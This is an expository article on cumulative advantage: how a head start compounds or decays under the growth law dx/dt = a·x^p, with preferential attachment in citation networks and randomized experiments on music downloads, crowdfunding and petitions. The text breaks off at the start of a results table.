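# Cumulative advantage: when a head start compounds and when it decays

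## What it means for a lead to grow or shrink

Cumulative advantage is a process in which having more of something raises the rate at which one gains more of it. A much-cited scientist attracts readers, some of whom cite the work again. A firm with many customers has more money to spend on winning new ones. A head start, or lead, is a measurable advantage of one competitor over another at a given date. If nothing opposes cumulative advantage, a lead should become lasting dominance. Some leads do, but others vanish within a few years in fields where the feedback looks just as plausible, and theorists have arguments for expecting either outcome.

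The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the idea its popular name in 1968. *The Matthew Effect in Science* takes its title from a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, "unto everyone that hath shall be given", and describes how famous researchers get far more credit than unknown ones for comparable work. Twenty years later, *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* added the case of R. C. Lewontin and J. L. Hubby, who published two papers back to back from one collaboration and swapped the order of their names. Lewontin was then much better known, and the paper with him as senior author received about 525 citations, compared with about 310 for the other. The comparison is imperfect because Hubby's paper described a method and Lewontin's reported the results of applying it.

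*Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) models competition between identical groups, one of which gets slightly ahead by chance. Members of the leading group are then slightly more likely to reach high status. In the model, even a minimal bonus of this kind compounds into a large and stable disparity between groups that never differed in ability.

Merton was struck by how often a lead does not keep growing. Harvard had been gathering prestige for 350 years and Columbia, his own university, for 230, yet those two and the Rockefeller together held only about a third of American Nobel laureates five years after the prize. He asked why they didn't have nearly all of them. He warned that "the extrapolation of local exponentials is notoriously misleading" and suggested some possible causes. Talented young researchers may leave a department to avoid being overshadowed by its eminent members.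 A rich university still keeps some departments short of money, so a smaller rival can concentrate its funds in those fields and surpass it there. Governments may spread research funds widely on democratic grounds. Merton called all of this speculation, and nobody had studied these forces systematically at the time.

Part of the disagreement is over what "cumulative advantage" means. In 2006 the sociologists DiPrete and Eirich complained that the literature on it was unclear about its models and tests, and they distinguished two usages of the term. *Intersectionality and Opportunity-Weighted Cumulative (Dis)advantage* (Hale, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) describes both. In the strict usage, the only one that bears on head starts, how much one gains of a single resource depends on how much of it one already has. Wealth that earns interest is a simple example. Scientific success is an indirect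 one, because it brings grants, which bring more success. The other usage, which DiPrete and Eirich call the Blau-Duncan approach after two scholars of social status, concerns differences between groups. An extra advantage such as a degree may be worth more to members of one group than to members of another, which can produce great inequality even when having a lead doesn't help anyone extend it.

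Authors differ on whether "cumulative advantage" describes one competitor or the distance between two. Bask and Bask (2015), in *Cumulative (Dis)Advantage and the Matthew Effect in Life-Course Analysis*, use the term only for one person's own rise and call the divergence between people the "Matthew effect". Lynn and Espy (2021), in *Cumulative advantage*, use "cumulative advantage" for the divergence. The distinction matters because, as Bask and Bask point out, two people can both be gaining, each from what they already have, while the gap between them narrows.

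### Three measures of a lead

Whether a gap narrows also depends on how one measures it. The *ratio gap* is the leader's level divided by the follower's. The *absolute gap* is the leader's level minus the follower's. The *time lag* is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level.

A lead can be measured as a ratio, an absolute gap or a time lag, and these can move in different directions at once. In an example from *What Is the Matthew Effect?*, one saver deposits $1,000 and another $100, both at 10 percent a year. After ten years the accounts hold $2,594 and $259. The ratio is still 10 to 1, but the absolute gap has grown from $900 to $2,335. The smaller account needs about 24 years to reach $1,000, and it will stay that far behind the larger one for as long as the interest rate holds.

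The choice of measure can change the conclusion. Hale and colleagues cite research in which an advantaged childhood was associated with eight extra years of healthy life for Black women and nine for White women. White women gained more in absolute terms, but the proportional benefit was similar. There is a strong case for using the absolute gap for money, since people spend dollars, not percentages. The ratio gap is the natural measure for market share, and the time lag matters most in a race where the first to arrive takes the prize.

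### The growth law

A single equation covers a surprising number of these cases:

dx/dt = a·x^p

Here x is a competitor's current size, dx/dt is the rate at which it is growing, a is a constant for how efficiently it grows, and p is the *feedback exponent*, which sets how strongly growth depends on current size. At p = 0, a competitor grows at a constant rate regardless of size. At p = 1, its growth rate is proportional to its size, as with compound interest. At p = 2, a competitor twice as large grows four times as fast.

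The equation has appeared independently in several fields. Eigen and Schuster discussed it in their theory of how self-copying molecules began, and *The monetary growth order* (von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry, 2012) applied it to money. *The Matthew effect in empirical data* (Perc, 2014) uses the same relation, which network scientists call preferential attachment, for citations, links and friendships.

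To solve it, divide both sides by x^p and integrate. For any p other than 1, starting from a level x₀, this gives

x(t) = [x₀^(1−p) + (1−p)·a·t]^(1/(1−p))

and for p = 1 it gives ordinary exponential growth, x(t) = x₀·e^(a·t). What happens to the ratio gap follows from the percentage growth rate, which is a·x^(p−1).

When p is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as a competitor gets bigger, so the follower grows faster in percentage terms. In the solution, the term with t keeps growing while the term with x₀ stays constant, so the starting level eventually hardly matters and the ratio gap shrinks towards 1. But if p is also above 0, the leader still adds more per period, so the absolute gap widens even as the ratio gap shrinks.

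With p equal to 1, both grow at the same percentage rate and the ratio gap never changes.

When p is above 1, the bigger competitor grows faster in percentage terms as well as absolute terms, so the ratio between the two grows at an accelerating rate. The bracket in the solution now shrinks, reaching zero at the finite time 1/((p−1)·a·x₀^(p−1)), when the level would be infinite. The leader would reach this point first. In practice, something runs out before then and the equation stops applying, but the ratio may already be enormous.

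Work in chemistry suggests that p depends on the mechanism, so one has to measure it rather than treat p = 1 as the normal case. Kamimura and Kaneko (2017), in *Exponential growth for self-reproduction in a catalytic reaction network*, simulated two kinds of molecule that help each other to replicate. When replication was slow, p was 2, because each new copy needs two molecules to meet. Fast replication packed the molecules into a dense cluster where only those at the edge had room to add a copy. The edge of a flat cluster grows as the square root of its size, so p fell to 1/2 (in three dimensions, 2/3). Proportional growth (p = 1) appeared only when one kind of molecule replicated and decayed much more slowly than the other.

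Small errors in it matter. Von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry worked out a century of growth with a at 0.05, that is, 5 percent interest when p is 1. In that case every deposit grows 148-fold. With p at 0.95, a deposit of one euro grows 87-fold and a deposit of a billion euros only 5.5-fold. (They wanted central banks to adopt an exponent below 1 for exactly this reason.)

### Why the time lag stays constant

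Followers catch up by the ratio gap when p is below 1 and fall behind when it is above 1, but their time lag stays the same in both cases.

Suppose both competitors follow the same law with the same a and p. Each one's rate of gain then depends only on its current level, so the follower grows at each level as fast as the leader did there. It therefore retraces the leader's path a fixed time later. The same is true of two cars that start two minutes apart on one road and take each stretch at the same speed. The cars are farther apart on fast stretches than on slow ones, but the second passes every milestone two minutes after the first.

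The algebra agrees. If L is the leader's level and F the follower's, then for p other than 1

time lag = (L^(1−p) − F^(1−p)) / ((1−p)·a)

Both terms in the numerator change at the same constant rate, (1−p)·a, so their difference never changes. (For p = 1, the lag is ln(L/F)/a.) When the leader has twice the follower's level, the lag formula is the one von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry give for the time an account takes to double.

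Two worked examples, both with a = 1, show how different the same constant lag can look. In the first, p = 0.5, so the square root of each level rises by half a unit per period. Over ten periods, the leader's square root rises from 2 to 7, taking its level from 4 to 49, while the follower's square root rises from 1 to 6, taking its level from 1 to 36. The follower needed two periods to reach the leader's starting level of 4, and it is still two periods behind at the end, since the leader reached 36 in period 8.

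When p = 2, the reciprocal of each level falls by one unit per period. If the leader starts at 1.1 and the follower at 1, a lead of 10 percent, then after 0.9 periods the leader is at 110 and the follower at 10. The leader is now at 11 times the follower's level, but the follower is still only an eleventh of a period behind, as it was at the start.

| | p = 0.5 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting levels | 4 and 1 | 1.1 and 1 |
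| Time elapsed | 10 periods | 0.9 periods |
| Final levels | 49 and 36 | 110 and 10 |
| Ratio gap | 4 → 1.36 | 1.1 → 11 |
| Absolute gap | 3 → 13 | 0.1 → 100 |
| Time lag | 2 → 2 periods | 0.09 → 0.09 periods |

When a leader is reported to be "pulling away", or a follower "closing in", the gap may be changing only because of the shape of the curve that both are climbing.

### What can change a time lag

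For the lag itself to change, something must differ between the competitors or pass between them. One may invest more, or have the better product, which amounts to a higher a. In the first example, give the follower an a of 1.2 instead of 1. Its square root now rises by 0.6 per period, from 1 to 7 in ten periods, and it draws level with the leader at 49. Or the follower may copy the leader, or pick up some of the leader's experience without paying for it. Makers of memory chips learn partly from one another's production, and firms in a patent race choose how much to spend. A developer whose AI speeds up its own AI research may raise its rate of progress in a way that its rivals cannot. (There is one exception. If a rises for everyone on the same date, the follower covers the leader's old ground faster than the leader did, and the lag shortens although the two are still alike.)

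The effect of a difference in a depends on p. Kamimura and Kaneko review the case of a reactor that holds the total quantity of two competing molecules fixed, so one can gain share only if the other loses it. With p below 1, both survive whatever their starting levels, an outcome Kamimura and Kaneko call "survival of everyone". The more efficient molecule still ends up with the larger share. At p = 1/2, von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry calculate, a molecule ten times as efficient as its competitor becomes a hundred times as numerous. With p equal to 1, the result is survival of the fittest, and the more efficient molecule takes everything, even from a tiny start. With p above 1, it is "survival of the first", because a molecule that already dominates can keep out a better one. At p = 2, in free growth, the competitor with the larger product of efficiency and starting level wins, so a challenger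 that starts at half the leader's level has to be more than twice as efficient to win.

Being early is decisive in itself only when p is above 1. At p = 1, a head start lasts only until someone better arrives, and below 1, its effect fades over time.

The answer depends on the simple reactor. *On the exclusion of exponential autocatalysts by sub-exponential autocatalysts* (2023) analyses competitors that draw on a limited resource, where the exponent alone no longer determines which molecule survives. An established molecule with p = 1 can never exclude a newcomer with p below 1, but an established molecule with p below 1 may leave too little of the resource for a newcomer with p = 1 to start growing. A newcomer with p above 1 fares even worse if it arrives in very small numbers, since its growth depends on already being numerous.

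### Two ways to misread a record

Regression to the mean can make a lead seem to decay when nobody has caught up, because whoever is ahead on a given date was probably lucky as well as good, and the luck does not repeat. In an example from *Inferring Cumulative Advantage from Longitudinal Records* (Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt, 2023), each person's score in each of two rounds is a fixed talent plus fresh luck, and talent and luck vary equally. On average, half of any first-round lead is gone in the second round, even though no one has learned or copied anything. But we cannot tell from the scores alone that this is the reason, because a model without talent, in which half of each first score carries over and luck supplies the rest, can produce the same statistics. Gelastopoulos and colleagues prove that every talent-and-luck model of this type has a counterpart without talent that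 produces the same statistics.

Survivorship bias misleads in the opposite direction. Someone who studies only today's dominant firms or scientists may find that most were ahead early, but this leaves out all the early leaders who faded. Merton observed a similar gap in the evidence on slow starters, since we know only of the "late bloomers" who eventually bloomed, not of those who lost support when young and gave up. He cites a sample of 120 university physicists in which thirty had started slowly and five of the thirty later became highly productive. But the sample deliberately over-represented eminent physicists, and all its members had stayed in the profession.

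## Citation networks: gains in proportion to what one already has

An urn of coloured balls is the simplest case of gains in proportion to current size (p = 1). Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. Mathematicians have studied this process, called the Pólya urn, since the 1920s.

If the urn starts with two red balls and one blue, red comes up first with probability 2/3, which raises its share to 3/4. Otherwise its share falls to 1/2. The average of these two shares, weighted by their probabilities, is 2/3, the same as red's starting share. Later draws also leave the expected share unchanged. If R of the N balls are red, red's expected share after the next draw is (R + R/N)/(N + 1), which equals R/N. Red's expected final share is therefore 2/3, so red keeps its head start on average.

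Individual runs vary widely. After n draws, the probability that red has gained exactly k balls is 2(k + 1)/((n + 1)(n + 2)), which increases linearly with k. In the long run, red's share settles at some value x, with probability density 2x. The share settles below one half with probability (1/2)² = 1/4, so red ends ahead with probability 3/4. It settles below one quarter with probability 1/16.

Most of this variation comes from the first few draws. The first draw changes red's share by at least eight percentage points, while the hundredth changes it by less than one. Nothing in the process pulls the share back afterwards, so the effects of early luck last. Luck matters less when the urn starts with more balls. Starting with 200 red and 100 blue gives the same expected final share, but about 95 percent of runs end with red between 61 and 72 percent.

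### Price's model and the square-root law

In a scientific literature, unlike the urn, new competitors keep arriving. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed in 1965 that most papers receive few citations and a handful receive a great many. In *A general theory of bibliometric and other cumulative advantage processes*, Price (1976) proposed an explanation in which "success breeds success". Each new paper cites m earlier ones on average, choosing each with probability proportional to k + r, where k is the number of citations the earlier paper already has. Without the constant r, which Price set to 1, a paper with no citations could never receive its first.

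Barabási and Albert (1999), in *Emergence of scaling in random networks*, independently arrived at almost the same model, with links between web pages as a leading example, and called the mechanism "preferential attachment". Their version amounts to setting r equal to m, so that a paper attracts citations in proportion to all its links, including its own references. They also tried a model in which the network grew but new nodes linked at random. Barabási (2002), in *Rich Get Richer*, recalls that the earliest nodes still gained the most links because they had the longest time to collect them, but they were too few and too small to match the hubs of the real web.

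Both models produce a power law, in which the share of papers with k citations falls as k^(−α) for large k. The exponent α is 2 + r/m, which is 3 in Barabási and Albert's model and slightly above 2 in Price's. With an exponent of 3, papers with 2,000 citations are an eighth as common as papers with 1,000.

An early paper's advantage follows from a short calculation. Measure time t by the number of papers published so far. The literature then contains mt references, each with two ends, making 2mt link ends in all. A paper with k links attracts any given new reference with probability k/(2mt), and each new paper makes m references, so

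dk/dt = m · k/(2mt) = k/(2t)

Dividing by k and integrating gives ln k = ½ ln t plus a constant. A paper that arrives at time tᵢ starts with the m references it makes, so

k(t) = m·√(t/tᵢ)

The number of citations a paper has received is its total links minus m, the number of papers it cites. In a field of 10,000 papers that each cite ten others, the 100th paper has 100 links, 90 of them citations received, and the 400th has 50 links, 40 of them received. The older paper will always have twice as many links.

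In the growth law, this case has p = 1 and a = 1/(2t), so a falls as the field fills with competitors. Since p = 1, the ratio gap stays constant, but the time lag grows because a is falling for every paper. The 400th paper reaches each level at four times the date the 100th did. If the field's output grows exponentially, this fourfold difference is a constant number of years. For other values of r, the square root becomes the power m/(m + r), so Price's r = 1 favours old papers even more strongly. *A phase transition for preferential attachment models with additive fitness (2020)* describes the rich-get-richer effect as really an "old-get-richer effect".

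### Does the first paper in a field win?

Newman (2008), in *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, tested this on 2,407 papers about the theory of networks, a field that barely existed in physics before 1998. Newman fitted r and α to the overall distribution of citations, so the prediction of how citations vary with a paper's age had no free parameters. The first tenth of the papers averaged 101 citations each. The second tenth averaged 26, compared with a prediction of about 22, and the most recent tenth averaged 0.08. The sample overstates the earliest papers' advantage, because Newman built it from five early, well-cited works and the papers that cite them.

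The results elsewhere were mixed. Papers on "strange matter", a topic in particle physics, showed a first-mover effect of about the predicted size over 24 years, with extra citations for papers from around 1999 to 2001. Papers on adult neural stem cells showed no first-mover effect. Newman argues that they were part of a larger literature on neural stem cells rather than a separate field, so the first of them already had plenty of competition. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because the same explanation could be given afterwards for any field that lacks the effect.

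A second test concerns the first entrant. The economist Herbert Simon modelled word use by assuming that each word of a text is new with probability ρ and otherwise repeats an earlier one at random. *Simon's fundamental rich-get-richer model entails a dominant first-mover advantage* (2016) shows that the first word then appears 1/ρ times as often as the trend among the other words implies. Barabási and Albert's 1999 paper had 9.78 times the citations implied by the trend among 692 later papers with "scale-free networks" in their titles, and the model predicted a factor of 9.46. This is one case, though a striking one, and the comparison works only for a field that clearly begins with a single paper.

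Newman found a substantial number of highly cited late papers, although in the model almost all citations go to the oldest papers and a late paper has practically no chance of receiving many. He picked out papers that were far ahead of others of the same date. One was a 2006 paper by Ohtsuki and colleagues on the evolution of cooperation, which had only 63 citations at the time. When Newman checked again five years later, in *Prediction of highly cited papers* (2013), it had 437.

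The fifty leading papers of this kind gained a median of 238 citations, compared with about 16 in random sets of fifty that started with the same total. Newman matched the sets on total citations, not paper by paper, so a few highly cited papers could have made up most of a control set's total. Proportional growth is a fairer comparison and shows a smaller difference. The median leading paper had 5.24 times as many citations as before, and the median control paper had 2.23 times as many. Being ahead of papers of the same age therefore predicted later success better than the existing number of citations alone did.

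### What changes when p is not 1

In *Connectivity of Growing Random Networks*, Krapivsky, Redner and Leyvraz worked out what happens when papers attract citations in proportion to k^p. In their simplified network, each new paper cites one earlier paper, and k is the number of citations a paper has received plus one for the reference it makes.

| p | Links of the largest node among t nodes | Resulting network |
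|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | grows as (ln t)^(1/(1−p)) | No dominant node; very large nodes are much rarer than under a power law |
| Exactly 1 | grows as √t | Power law with exponent 3 |
| Between 1 and 2 | nearly t | One node links to almost all others |
| Above 2 | nearly t | One node links to all but a finite number, and the first node may link to every other |

Suppose a paper attracts citations at a rate proportional to its number of links raised to the power p. In a network of a million papers, leaving constant factors aside, the most-linked paper would have about 190 links at p = 1/2, 1,000 at p = 1, and nearly a million above p = 1. At p = 1, the distribution of links follows a power law with exponent 3, but changing only the rate at which uncited papers attract their first citation can move the exponent to any other value above 2.

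A single paper takes over when the exponent p is above 1. If one paper already has nearly all of the t citations, its weight in the draw is about t^p, while the other papers' combined weight is about t. The probability that the next citation goes to another paper is therefore roughly t^(1−p), which shrinks towards zero as t grows.

For p between 1 and 2, these small probabilities still add up to infinity over time, so other papers keep collecting citations, though their share of the total shrinks toward zero. For p above 2, the sum is finite, so there is a real chance that every later paper cites only the first. At p = 3, the formula from Krapivsky and colleagues puts that chance at 27 percent. Krapivsky and Redner (2023), in *The Magic of Networks Grown by Redirection*, call a paper that receives all the citations a "bible".

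In *Connectivity transitions in networks with super-linear preferential attachment*, Oliveira and Spencer later rigorously proved that the takeover occurs when p is above 1. They also proved that when p is above 1.5, only finitely many papers receive two or more citations, however long the literature grows. When p is above 1.25, only finitely many receive four or more.

### Measured values of p

It is hard to estimate p from a snapshot of citation counts. Krapivsky and colleagues tried with 783,339 papers, the most cited of which had 8,904 citations. That maximum fitted a p of about 0.86 and a p of 1 with a power-law exponent of 2.5 equally well. For p between about 0.8 and 1, the distributions are nearly identical up to 1,000 links.

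A better method uses dated records. It groups papers of the same age by the number of citations they already have, then averages how many each group gains in the following year. The slope of gains against existing citations on logarithmic axes is p. Because individual papers vary so much, Jeong, Néda and Barabási, in *Measuring preferential attachment for evolving networks*, instead added up the gains of all papers with up to k citations and fitted a curve to the running total.

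The estimate of p depends on the method. Golosovsky and Solomon (2013), in *The transition towards immortality*, followed 40,195 physics papers from 1984 for about 25 years. Averaging within groups gave a p of 1 for young papers, rising to 1.28 as they aged, while the running total gave 1 throughout, to within 0.05. Golosovsky and Solomon then calculated the average number of citations and the share of uncited papers that each result implied. Only the group averages were consistent with the record. Citation counts are whole numbers with a few very large values, so errors in the running total do not cancel.

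Ignoring age can also hide feedback, because papers with many citations tend to be old, and old papers attract less new interest. In *Estimating the dynamics of kernel-based evolving networks*, Csárdi and colleagues obtained an exponent of 0.85 for citations in high-energy physics when they ignored age and 1.14 when they included it.

The lowest recent estimate for citations, from Miura and Sakata's *From Rapid Release to Reinforced Elite* (2025), may suffer from the first of these problems because it too uses a running total. Miura and Sakata found that citations are more unequal among preprints, which researchers post online before journal review, than in comparable journals. Feedback alone would require a p of about 1.3 to produce that much inequality, but they measured less than 1. They attribute much of the difference to author prestige.

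| Network | p | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Physics papers of 1984 | 1, rising to 1.28 with age | Golosovsky and Solomon, averages by group |
| The same papers | 1 ± 0.05 | Golosovsky and Solomon, running total |
| *Physical Review Letters* papers of 1988 | about 1 | Jeong and colleagues, running total |
| High-energy physics papers | 0.85, or 1.14 allowing for age | Csárdi and colleagues |
| Preprints | below 1 | Miura and Sakata, running total |
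| US patents | 1.12 to 1.38 | four methods on one data set, cited by Golosovsky and Solomon |
| Internet connections | 1.05 | Jeong and colleagues, running total |
| Film actors who appear together | 0.81 | Jeong and colleagues, running total |
| Scientists who write papers together | 0.79 | Jeong and colleagues, running total |

For citations, p is close to 1 and probably somewhat above it after adjusting for age. It seems to be lower for collaboration, perhaps because a person has time for only so many partners. *Identifying time dependence in network growth* (2020) points out that most of these methods assume the attachment rule, including p, stays fixed over the period.

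If p is really about 1.25, the main reason no single physics paper has collected nearly all the citations is that papers age. In Golosovsky and Solomon's data, the constant a fell roughly with the square of a paper's age, so feedback has only a few years to take effect. Most papers stop attracting citations after six to ten years. Those that collect enough before then continue to be cited, and Golosovsky and Solomon describe their citation lifetime as practically infinite. In these data, a p above 1 therefore appears as a threshold that a minority of papers cross. Even without ageing, a p only slightly above 1 produces a near power law for a very long time before one node collects nearly all the links.

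### Better latecomers

Papers of the same age have widely different citation histories, and some "sleeping beauties" take off only after years of neglect. The basic model predicts similar histories for these papers because it treats all papers as equally good. Bianconi and Barabási, in *Competition and multiscaling in evolving networks*, therefore gave each node a fixed *fitness* η, its ability to attract links, and made attachment proportional to η·k. A node's links then grow as (t/tᵢ)^β, where β is proportional to its fitness. When all nodes are equally fit, β is 1/2, which gives the square-root law.

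Any node with a higher β eventually overtakes one with a lower β, however late it starts. Suppose the tenth paper in a field has a β of 0.4 and a later one has a β of 0.6. If the later paper arrives 100th, it matches the tenth paper's citation count when the field has 10,000 papers. If it arrives 1,000th, it doesn't catch up until the field has ten million.

The fittest node's share of the links depends on how fitness varies across nodes. Bianconi and Barabási distinguish three regimes in *Bose-Einstein condensation in complex networks*. When all nodes are equally fit, the earliest ones lead. When fitness varies moderately, fitter nodes gain more links, but no node keeps a fixed fraction of them as the network grows. For some distributions of fitness, one node does keep a fixed fraction, even though p is still 1. *First to Market is not Everything* (2007) analyzes the model rigorously.

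When p is above 1, a better latecomer may never get started. In an urn where an incumbent has 100 balls and a newcomer who is twice as fit has one, the newcomer's weight in each draw is 2 × 1^p against the incumbent's 100^p. At p = 1, the newcomer has about a 2 percent chance of winning the next ball and will certainly lead in the end. At p = 2, that chance is 0.02 percent and falls with every ball the incumbent gains. Over all future draws, the newcomer then has only about a 2 percent chance of gaining a second ball.

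### How long a contest stays open

Knowing who eventually wins is of little use if the contest takes a long time to settle. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2014), in *Duration and Intensity of Cumulative Advantage Competitions*, measured the length of a two-colour contest by the time of the last tie, after which one side leads for good. Jiang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), in *On the Duration and Intensity of Competitions in Nonlinear Pólya Urn Processes*, extended the analysis to other values of p.

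| p | Equally fit rivals: chance of a tie after time t | One rival fitter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/2 | 1: the lead changes hands forever | The fitter wins, usually soon |
| 1/2 to 1 | falls as t^(1/2−p) | The fitter wins, usually soon |
| Exactly 1 | falls as t^(−1/2) | The fitter wins, but sometimes extremely late |
| Above 1 | falls as t^(1/2−p) | Either may win; chance of a late tie falls as t^(1−p) |

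When competitors start equal, stronger feedback produces a permanent leader sooner. At p = 1, with one ball each at the start, about 8 percent of contests tie again at some point after the first 100 draws, and 0.8 percent do so after the first 10,000. Very long contests are still common enough that the average time until the last tie is infinite.

At p = 1, a small difference in fitness can prolong the contest, whereas it shortens the contest when p is below 1 or there is no feedback. If the fitter side starts with one ball and is 10 percent fitter, the chance of a late tie falls no faster than t^(−0.1). Making the contest a hundred times longer then cuts that chance by at most about 37 percent, compared with 90 percent when the sides are equally fit. An early run of luck can put the less fit side so far ahead that the fitter one needs an enormous number of draws to recover, which Jiang,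 Sun and colleagues call the "struggle of the fittest". Few ties occur along the way, so an observer would see the less fit side hold a long, apparently secure lead.

Contests between unequals outlast those between equals only when the fitness ratio is below about 1 + 1/(2x), where x is the number of balls the fitter side starts with. With one ball, an advantage of up to 50 percent can prolong the contest. With 100 balls, the limit is half a percent, and a 10 percent advantage usually ends the contest early.

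### Is it feedback or quality?

Power laws can arise without preferential attachment, although *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) observes that researchers often treat them as evidence of it. In *Scale-free Networks without Growth or Preferential Attachment* (2002), Caldarelli and colleagues described a mechanism they called "good-get-richer", in which each node has a fixed fitness and the probability of a link between two nodes depends only on their fitnesses. The network does not grow, and having many links does not help a node gain more, yet the number of links per node follows a power law for various distributions of fitness.

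Golosovsky (2018), in *Preferential attachment mechanism of complex network growth*, carried the objection further, to the dated records themselves. Suppose each paper gains citations at random, at an average rate set by its quality and age, and existing citations have no influence at all. Let N(K) be the number of papers of a given age with K citations. Their average gain in the next period is then

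A · (K + 1) · N(K + 1)/N(K)

where A depends only on age. If quality varies widely, nearly as many papers have K + 1 citations as have K, provided K is large. The last factor is then close to 1, and the average gain is proportional to K + 1, just as in Price's model with r = 1.

The reason is that a citation count is evidence of quality. Papers with 100 citations are mostly better than papers of the same age with 10, so they gain about ten times as many the next year, whether or not the count influences anyone. If all papers were equally good, the last factor would be inversely proportional to K + 1, and the apparent feedback would disappear. A simulation of 400,000 papers supported this. It also accounted for a mismatch between the measurements, which put r at about 1 in most networks, and Barabási and Albert's version, which requires r to equal m. The talent-and-luck models of Gelastopoulos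 and colleagues have the same difficulty.

The first of several replies comes from Golosovsky, who accepts that quality alone cannot explain growth faster than proportional, so the p of 1.28 for older physics papers points to some real feedback. Quality alone also doesn't explain how real networks cluster, with papers that cite each other also citing the same third paper.

Another approach is to estimate the effects of quality and feedback at once. A lucky year should help a paper afterwards only if there is feedback. In *PAFit*, Pham, Sheridan and Shimodaira (2017) provide software that estimates the attachment rule and each node's fitness together, and they found both effects in a network of scientific collaborators. However, the method needs fitness to stay constant. A scientist who moves to a better laboratory will gain collaborators for years afterwards, which would look like feedback.

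A third reply is that feedback has a simple cause. Authors don't know the citation counts of the whole literature, but they do copy references. In *Organization of Growing Random Networks*, Krapivsky and Redner model each new paper as citing either a randomly chosen earlier paper or, with some fixed probability, that paper's reference instead. A paper with 50 citations appears in 50 reference lists, so an author who copies is 50 times as likely to come across it as a paper with one. A paper's chance of being cited again is therefore proportional to its citations plus a constant, even if no author considers popularity. Vazquez (2026), in *Local network growth*, argues that such local rules also produce the clustering that the basic model lacks.

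Copying references is a plausible way for citations to lead to more citations, but it doesn't establish how strong this feedback is relative to quality. When Golosovsky and colleagues fitted a copying model to real citations, they found that authors first located papers according to fitness, rather than at random, and then followed those papers' references. Feedback and quality probably both affect citations. Measuring them separately requires giving some competitors early success at random, as experimenters have done with songs and petitions.

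## Music charts and petitions: experiments that hand out early success

Download counts raise the same problem as citation counts, since a popular song may keep gaining because listeners follow the count or because it is better. To see why past records cannot separate the two, suppose that

later success = b × (early success) + c × (quality) + luck

where b is the strength of feedback and c is the direct effect of quality. A researcher who cannot observe quality, and who fits a straight line to later success against early success, will find a slope of

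b + c × Cov(quality, early success) / Var(early success)

The second term is positive whenever better competitors tend to do better early on, so the slope can be steep even if b is zero. Collecting more data doesn't shrink this term. But if an experimenter hands out early success at random, that success is uncorrelated with quality and the second term disappears. The later difference between recipients and everyone else then measures only feedback.

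### Eight copies of one music market

A real market also runs only once, so nobody can see which other songs might have become hits. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) avoided this problem by running the same market several times. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by bands that listeners were very unlikely to know. Between October 2004 and March 2005, 14,341 people took part, most of them young Americans who came from a website for teenagers. They could play any song, rate it from one to five stars and then download it free.

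The site randomly assigned a fifth of its visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. It assigned a tenth to each of eight "worlds", whose members also saw how often earlier members of their own world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero. The experiment measured a song's quality, meaning its appeal to this audience, by its share of downloads in the independent group.

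Salganik and colleagues ran two experiments of about 7,000 people each, with roughly 700 in each world. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid, in random order for each visitor, with download counts beside them. In the second, members of the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, which made popularity much harder to ignore.

Inequality among songs rose with social influence. Salganik and colleagues measured inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs have equal shares of downloads and approaches 1 when one song has them all. In both experiments, all eight worlds were more unequal than the independent group. The sorted list also produced more inequality than the grid.

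Success also became harder to predict. For each song, Salganik and colleagues averaged the difference in market share between every pair of worlds. To account for chance, they compared this with the difference between random halves of the independent group. The worlds differed more than the halves did, and again the gap was larger with the sorted list. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

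The comparison between the two experiments is less reliable than the comparisons within each. Women made up 36 percent of participants in the first and 74 percent in the second, because the recruits came from different parts of the teenagers' website. Sorting the list advertised which songs were popular, but it also made unpopular songs harder to find. The markets were also small, with about 830 downloads per world in the first experiment and 1,010 in the second, or about 17 and 21 per song.

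### An upside-down chart

Chance decided which songs got ahead in Music Lab, but in a follow-up published in 2008, Salganik and Watts deliberately gave the lead to less popular songs. They let a market of 48 songs run for a while and then, in two worlds, inverted the chart. The most popular song traded its download count and place on the list with the least popular, the second with the 47th, and so on through 24 pairs. After that, only real downloads changed the counts.

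The false chart gave the weaker songs more downloads than their quality warranted. But when the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt reanalysed the data in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019), he found that the good songs recovered much of the lost ground. The inversion had put the worse song ahead in 20 of the 24 pairs. In all 20, the better song then took a larger share of the pair's downloads than the chart had shown, so the false lead shrank. In most pairs, the better song got more downloads than the worse one after the swap.

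The largest swap was between the songs ranked first and last before the inversion. Among the second half of the listeners, the song originally ranked first beat the one originally ranked last by 75 downloads to 74 in one world and by 99 to 58 in the other, even though it had started at the bottom of a list that visitors had to scroll to see. The experiment ended while the rankings were still correcting, so it doesn't show whether every good song would have regained its place.

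### Gifts on four websites

Music Lab was an artificial market with free goods. In 2014, van de Rijt, Kang, Restivo and Patil published experiments on four working websites. They gave gifts to randomly chosen recipients and tracked what other users did afterwards, leaving their own gifts out of the totals. Healy (2014) quotes the results at length in *success breeds success up to a point*.

On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, the researchers donated to 100 of 200 new, unfunded projects. Other people later funded 70 percent of the projects that had received a donation and 39 percent of the rest. On Epinions, a site that paid reviewers according to how helpful users found them, the researchers rated some of 305 good but unrated reviews "very helpful". They also gave an award to some of 521 highly productive Wikipedia editors. A month later, those editors had received noticeably more awards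 from fellow editors than the others had. On Change.org, the researchers added a dozen signatures to 100 of 200 new petitions, but the effect was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.079).

Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016), in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, repeated the petition experiment with more petitions and more initial signatures. They posted 400 near-identical petitions for higher taxes on the rich and started each with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures from volunteers who supported the cause. Most of the later signatures came from people who signed many of the petitions, including one who signed 321. Without these repeat signers, the average number of later signatures per petition rose with the number of initial signatures, from 0.47 to 0.51, 0.62 and 0.81. Each additional later signature required about 150 more initial ones.

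| Experiment | Gift | Average later support without it | With it | Extra support per unit given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
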